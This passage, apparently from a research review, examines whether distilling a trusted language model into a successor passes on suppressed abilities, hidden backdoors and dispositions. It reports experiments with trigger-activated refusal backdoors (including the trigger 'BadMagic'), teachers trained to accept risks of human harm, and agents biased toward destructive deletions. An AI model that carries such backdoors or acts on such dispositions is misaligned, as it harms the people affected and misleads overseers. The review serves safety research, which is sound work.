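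Developers don't usually have a clean model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues tried a more practical method, unlearn-and-distil. They suppressed the unwanted ability with a standard unlearning method, then distilled the resulting model into a student with random starting weights. Every student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some came close to a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The weakest result, in arithmetic, came from a poor teacher, which got only 62% of additions and subtractions right and still solved 6.8% of multiplications and divisions. The best teacher's figures were 80% and 1.3%.

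Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise.

With α = 0 the student starts as the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. Raising α made the student more resistant to relearning, but it also needed more training to recover the abilities worth keeping. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. In a more realistic test, on hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity in Gemma 2 2B, UNDO also slowed relearning, but it lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average. Some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the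 distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training.

These results are a reason to start a successor from fresh weights rather than copied ones. A successor that inherits a trusted model's weights also inherits any abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove, and tests of its outputs may not reveal them. The growth recipe that Mallik and colleagues used, which multiplies the old weights by 0.4 and adds noise, looks much like UNDO with α = 0.6. It might also weaken suppressed abilities, unless the successor relearns them from its new training data.

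Refusal is visible in a model's outputs, so the results weakly suggest that a fresh student would learn it, and that it might even become harder to undo. One hypothesis is that pre-training teaches a model to play many characters, later training selects one, and distillation would pass on mainly that one. Hidden goals are harder to predict. A goal that never affects the distillation data might not transfer, just as Korean did not, while one that slightly affects many answers might. Reinforcement learning after distillation could also introduce new misalignment, wherever the starting weights came from.

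### How faithful is the copy?

Student models often copy their teachers less closely than the students' accuracy suggests. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, or how often it gives the same answer as its teacher. Fidelity exceeded 99% with a small network on simple handwritten digits, but reached at most about 86% on new images with larger networks on CIFAR-100. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much, so a good part of that agreement came from both networks being right.

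Students failed to match their teachers even when they had enough size and data. A student with the same architecture as its teacher gave the teacher's answer on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Agreement with the teacher stayed low when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but jumped to nearly 100% at 37.5%. Starting from the teacher's weights from before its training did not help: agreement on new images was 77.1%, against 77.2% for a random start.

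Starting a successor close to the trusted model's final weights gives a faithful copy, but the unlearning experiments suggest that it also preserves suppressed abilities. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over from small image classifiers to language models.

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that distillation works mainly as regularisation, which keeps the student from fitting its training data too confidently. In their image and audio experiments, the uninformative dummy teacher often gave the best accuracy. A real teacher did better in their small language models, which predicted the next character of Shakespeare's plays. Its best students reached 58.3% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for the best students of the dummy teacher and 57.4% for independent models.

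Even there, as with the researchers' image classifiers, the students mostly learned to share their teacher's mistakes. Distillation raised agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by little more than 2 where it was right. As the researchers widened the student from a tenth of the teacher's width to its full width, this gain grew about 2.4-fold on the teacher's correct predictions and more than fivefold on its wrong ones. They did not test students larger than the teacher, but if the trend continued, a larger successor would share even more of its predecessor's mistakes.

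Some of this imbalance is expected, because the training labels already push every student towards the answers the teacher gets right, while only the teacher's outputs push students towards the teacher's mistakes. Like any prior, distillation should therefore have the most influence on what the task's labels leave open, such as how a model behaves when its goals conflict with someone's safety. So the regularisation view may explain why students become more accurate while explaining little about which tendencies they acquire.

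### Learning from text or from probabilities

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) compared students trained on a teacher's text with students trained on its next-token probabilities, using small Qwen and Gemma models. Some teachers had been trained on a benchmark, and others had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. The students learned from either 3,000 number lists or answers to 3,000 general questions.

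The table shows the percentage scores of the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, on two sets of science questions. The clean teacher had not trained on the benchmark in question.

| What the student learned from | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, benchmark teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, benchmark teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 26.26 | 26.26 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Number lists, text | 28.28 | 29.80 | 47.44 | 56.31 |
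| Number lists, probabilities | 28.28 | 29.29 | 51.96 | 55.46 |
| General questions, text | 26.26 | 31.31 | 49.23 | 57.25 |
| General questions, probabilities | 25.76 | 29.80 | 48.98 | 56.66 |

The GPQA gains are small. The student began close to guessing on the test's 198 four-option questions, and its largest gain was ten questions. The ARC result is more convincing, because the benchmark teacher's students beat the clean teacher's by 3.5 to 8.9 points and the benchmark teacher had trained on separate questions. The Gemma students hardly improved on ARC, but their fine-tuned teacher scored slightly lower than the original Gemma, so it had no improvement to pass on. Number lists seem unlikely to carry facts about science, so perhaps the students learned something more general about answering multiple-choice questions.

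The backdoor behaved differently. The next table shows the percentage of trigger-containing prompts each student refused after learning from the general questions. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of these prompts. One trigger consisted of common words ("name", "difference" and "many"), and the other was the made-up word "BadMagic".

| Student | Original model, common words | Text, common words | Probabilities, common words | Probabilities, "BadMagic" |
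|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 17.0 |

Across four triggers and both kinds of data, students that learned from text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the original models (2.2%), while students that matched probabilities refused 20.5%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the difference is large and appears in both model families.

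A rough calculation shows why probabilities reveal more. If the backdoor raises the chance that the teacher refuses an ordinary question from 0.01% to 0.1%, it adds about three refusals to 3,000 sampled answers, which may well be too few for the student to learn from. A student that matches probabilities sees the raised probability on every question. The common words probably helped because they often appeared in the questions, so the student repeatedly saw how the teacher reacted to parts of the trigger. The backdoor in *Beyond Owls* also needed far more data to pass through text than through probabilities.

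### Dispositions in ordinary answers

Some tendencies transfer easily through training on text, even between model families. In *Imprinting* (2026), Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of human harm when those risks stood in the way of its goals, and another to avoid them. Both copies and the original then acted as teachers, answering the same science and maths questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that all three could answer correctly, so the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then trained students from other model families, each on one teacher's answers.

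The table shows how often each model avoided harm in ManagerBench, a test in which an agent must choose between its task and someone's safety.

| Model | Harm-accepting version (%) | Original version (%) | Harm-avoiding version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Qwen3-32B teacher itself | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, taught by that version | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, taught by that version | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

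The students reproduced most of the difference between the teachers, although Granite comes from another company, IBM. A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. However, students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more cautious when only property was at risk, so they had not become better at judging danger to people.

Teachers built from a Mistral model had a weaker effect. The two trained versions differed by 26.8 points, almost as much as the Qwen versions (31.4 points). Yet the difference was smaller in Ministral-8B and almost absent in Granite, and in Qwen2.5-7B the results for the original teacher did not consistently fall between those for the other two. Tang and Yen don't know why. A trusted model's disposition may therefore pass to one successor but not another.

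Preferences hidden in number lists usually transfer only between models that share a starting model, but this disposition transferred without one. To find what carried it, Tang and Yen identified the tokens where the two teachers would have written different things. These made up about 2% of the text and included everyday words such as "rather" and "outcome". Compared with leaving out the same number of random tokens, leaving these out of training cut the difference between the two Granite students from 26.1 points to 9.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference fell from 27.1 to 19.6. Having another model reword the answers did not remove the effect.

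Later safety training did not erase the harm acceptance that students had learned from their teacher. After preference training, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 39.3% of cases if it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher and in 52.1% if it had learned from the original teacher. For Granite, the figures were 65.5% and 72.5%. Fine-tuning on example safety answers was worse than no safety training. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students, and they complied with more harmful requests.

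In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found a similar effect in models that use tools. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on tasks in which deleting a file or account was the right thing to do, then had this teacher write plans for unrelated safe tasks. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or a destructive tool and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, this student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

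Part of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. The teachers' short plans apparently taught students to act at once, which counts against them in a test that scores the first action. In a second test, where agents could investigate before acting, the biased teacher's student chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of trials. A better control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible tools instead of destructive ones, did so in 4.9%.

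The size of the effect is uncertain, since three training runs of the first test gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. A smaller teacher could still influence a larger student. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student's rate rose from 1.2% to 16.0%. A Qwen student's rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5% with the Llama teacher, but in one of the three runs it was well below the original model's rate.

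Distillation also passed on a cautious habit. In tasks where deletion was the right choice, students whose teacher was trained on reversible tools chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. These students were too cautious, and they may have copied the reversible actions in their training data, because Dang and colleagues' filter removed only destructive ones.

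### When distilled refusals backfire

Refusals can fail to carry over in distillation even though the student sees them directly. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on a separate test. The figure for o1-mini itself was 3.1%.

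| Student | Before | After all of o1-mini's answers | After its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's increase was small enough to be due to chance. A language model sorted the answers and classified about a third as careful discussions on the edge of a harmful topic and 57% as simple refusals. Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start. Perhaps the full set taught students to engage with harmful requests without teaching them the judgement that kept o1-mini's answers safe.

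The study can't separate the effect of o1-mini's answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself, because it compares the students only with themselves before training. They had already learned to refuse, and many kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Llama's score on school maths problems also fell, from 70.4% to 62.6%, and was no better after training on simple refusals only, so the fine-tuning did some general damage. Comparing the students with one fine-tuned for just as long on harmless answers would show how much of the lost safety came from o1-mini's answers.

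Deliberative alignment also gives the student the teacher's reasoning. The teacher, a reasoning model, reads a safety policy, thinks through a request and answers it, and the student trains on both the reasoning and the answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, though they often answered the same requests safely on another try.

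When a student wrote one of those unsafe answers, its probabilities and hidden features differed less from those of the model it had started from than when it wrote a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers to each request and chose the one whose hidden features were least like the original model's. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average, while choosing at random hardly changed it. Their method also lowered maths scores by 7.6% and general knowledge scores by 11.4%.

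It isn't clear that the original model causes the unsafe answers. It would not have written out safety reasoning, so any answer without such reasoning will look more like one of its own. Still, the result fits the unlearning experiments, in which training an existing model to match clean outputs did not remove its prior knowledge.

In the same study, larger teachers did not always produce safer students, but small ones did more damage to students' other abilities. Qwen2.5-14B lost 48% to 57% of its performance on general tests when it learned from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. This is a risk for developers who want a small trusted model to guide a stronger successor. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's "alignment seeds" could cause similar losses if they had to supply reasoning as well as structure.

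### Broad and conditional behaviours

A habit such as taking risks can influence many answers, while a backdoor affects few answers unless the trigger is present. This would explain why Tang and Yen's disposition passed through text but Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor did not. Dang and colleagues also tested a conditional habit, using a teacher that had learned to choose destructive actions only after a trigger phrase. Its students picked up none of this behaviour. But the teacher had learned the habit weakly, acting destructively in 18% to 64% of triggered trials, so the result is poor evidence about stronger habits.

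Refusal is conditional too, because it depends on the request being harmful. If a developer distils a trusted model on ordinary questions alone, the model's sampled answers will contain few refusals for the successor to learn from. The successor might need fewer examples to learn refusals than to learn a backdoor, because training on general text has already taught it something about what is harmful but nothing about a trigger like "BadMagic". Tang and Yen found no consistent change in how often students complied with harmful requests, but their teachers barely differed in this either, so there was little difference to pass on.

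Matching the trusted model's probabilities might pass on more of its refusals, but it would also pass on more of any backdoor the developer doesn't know about. Adding harmful prompts to the distillation data and training on sampled refusals looks less likely to pass on a backdoor, as long as the refusals are plain, but it would not protect the successor from a broad bad habit.
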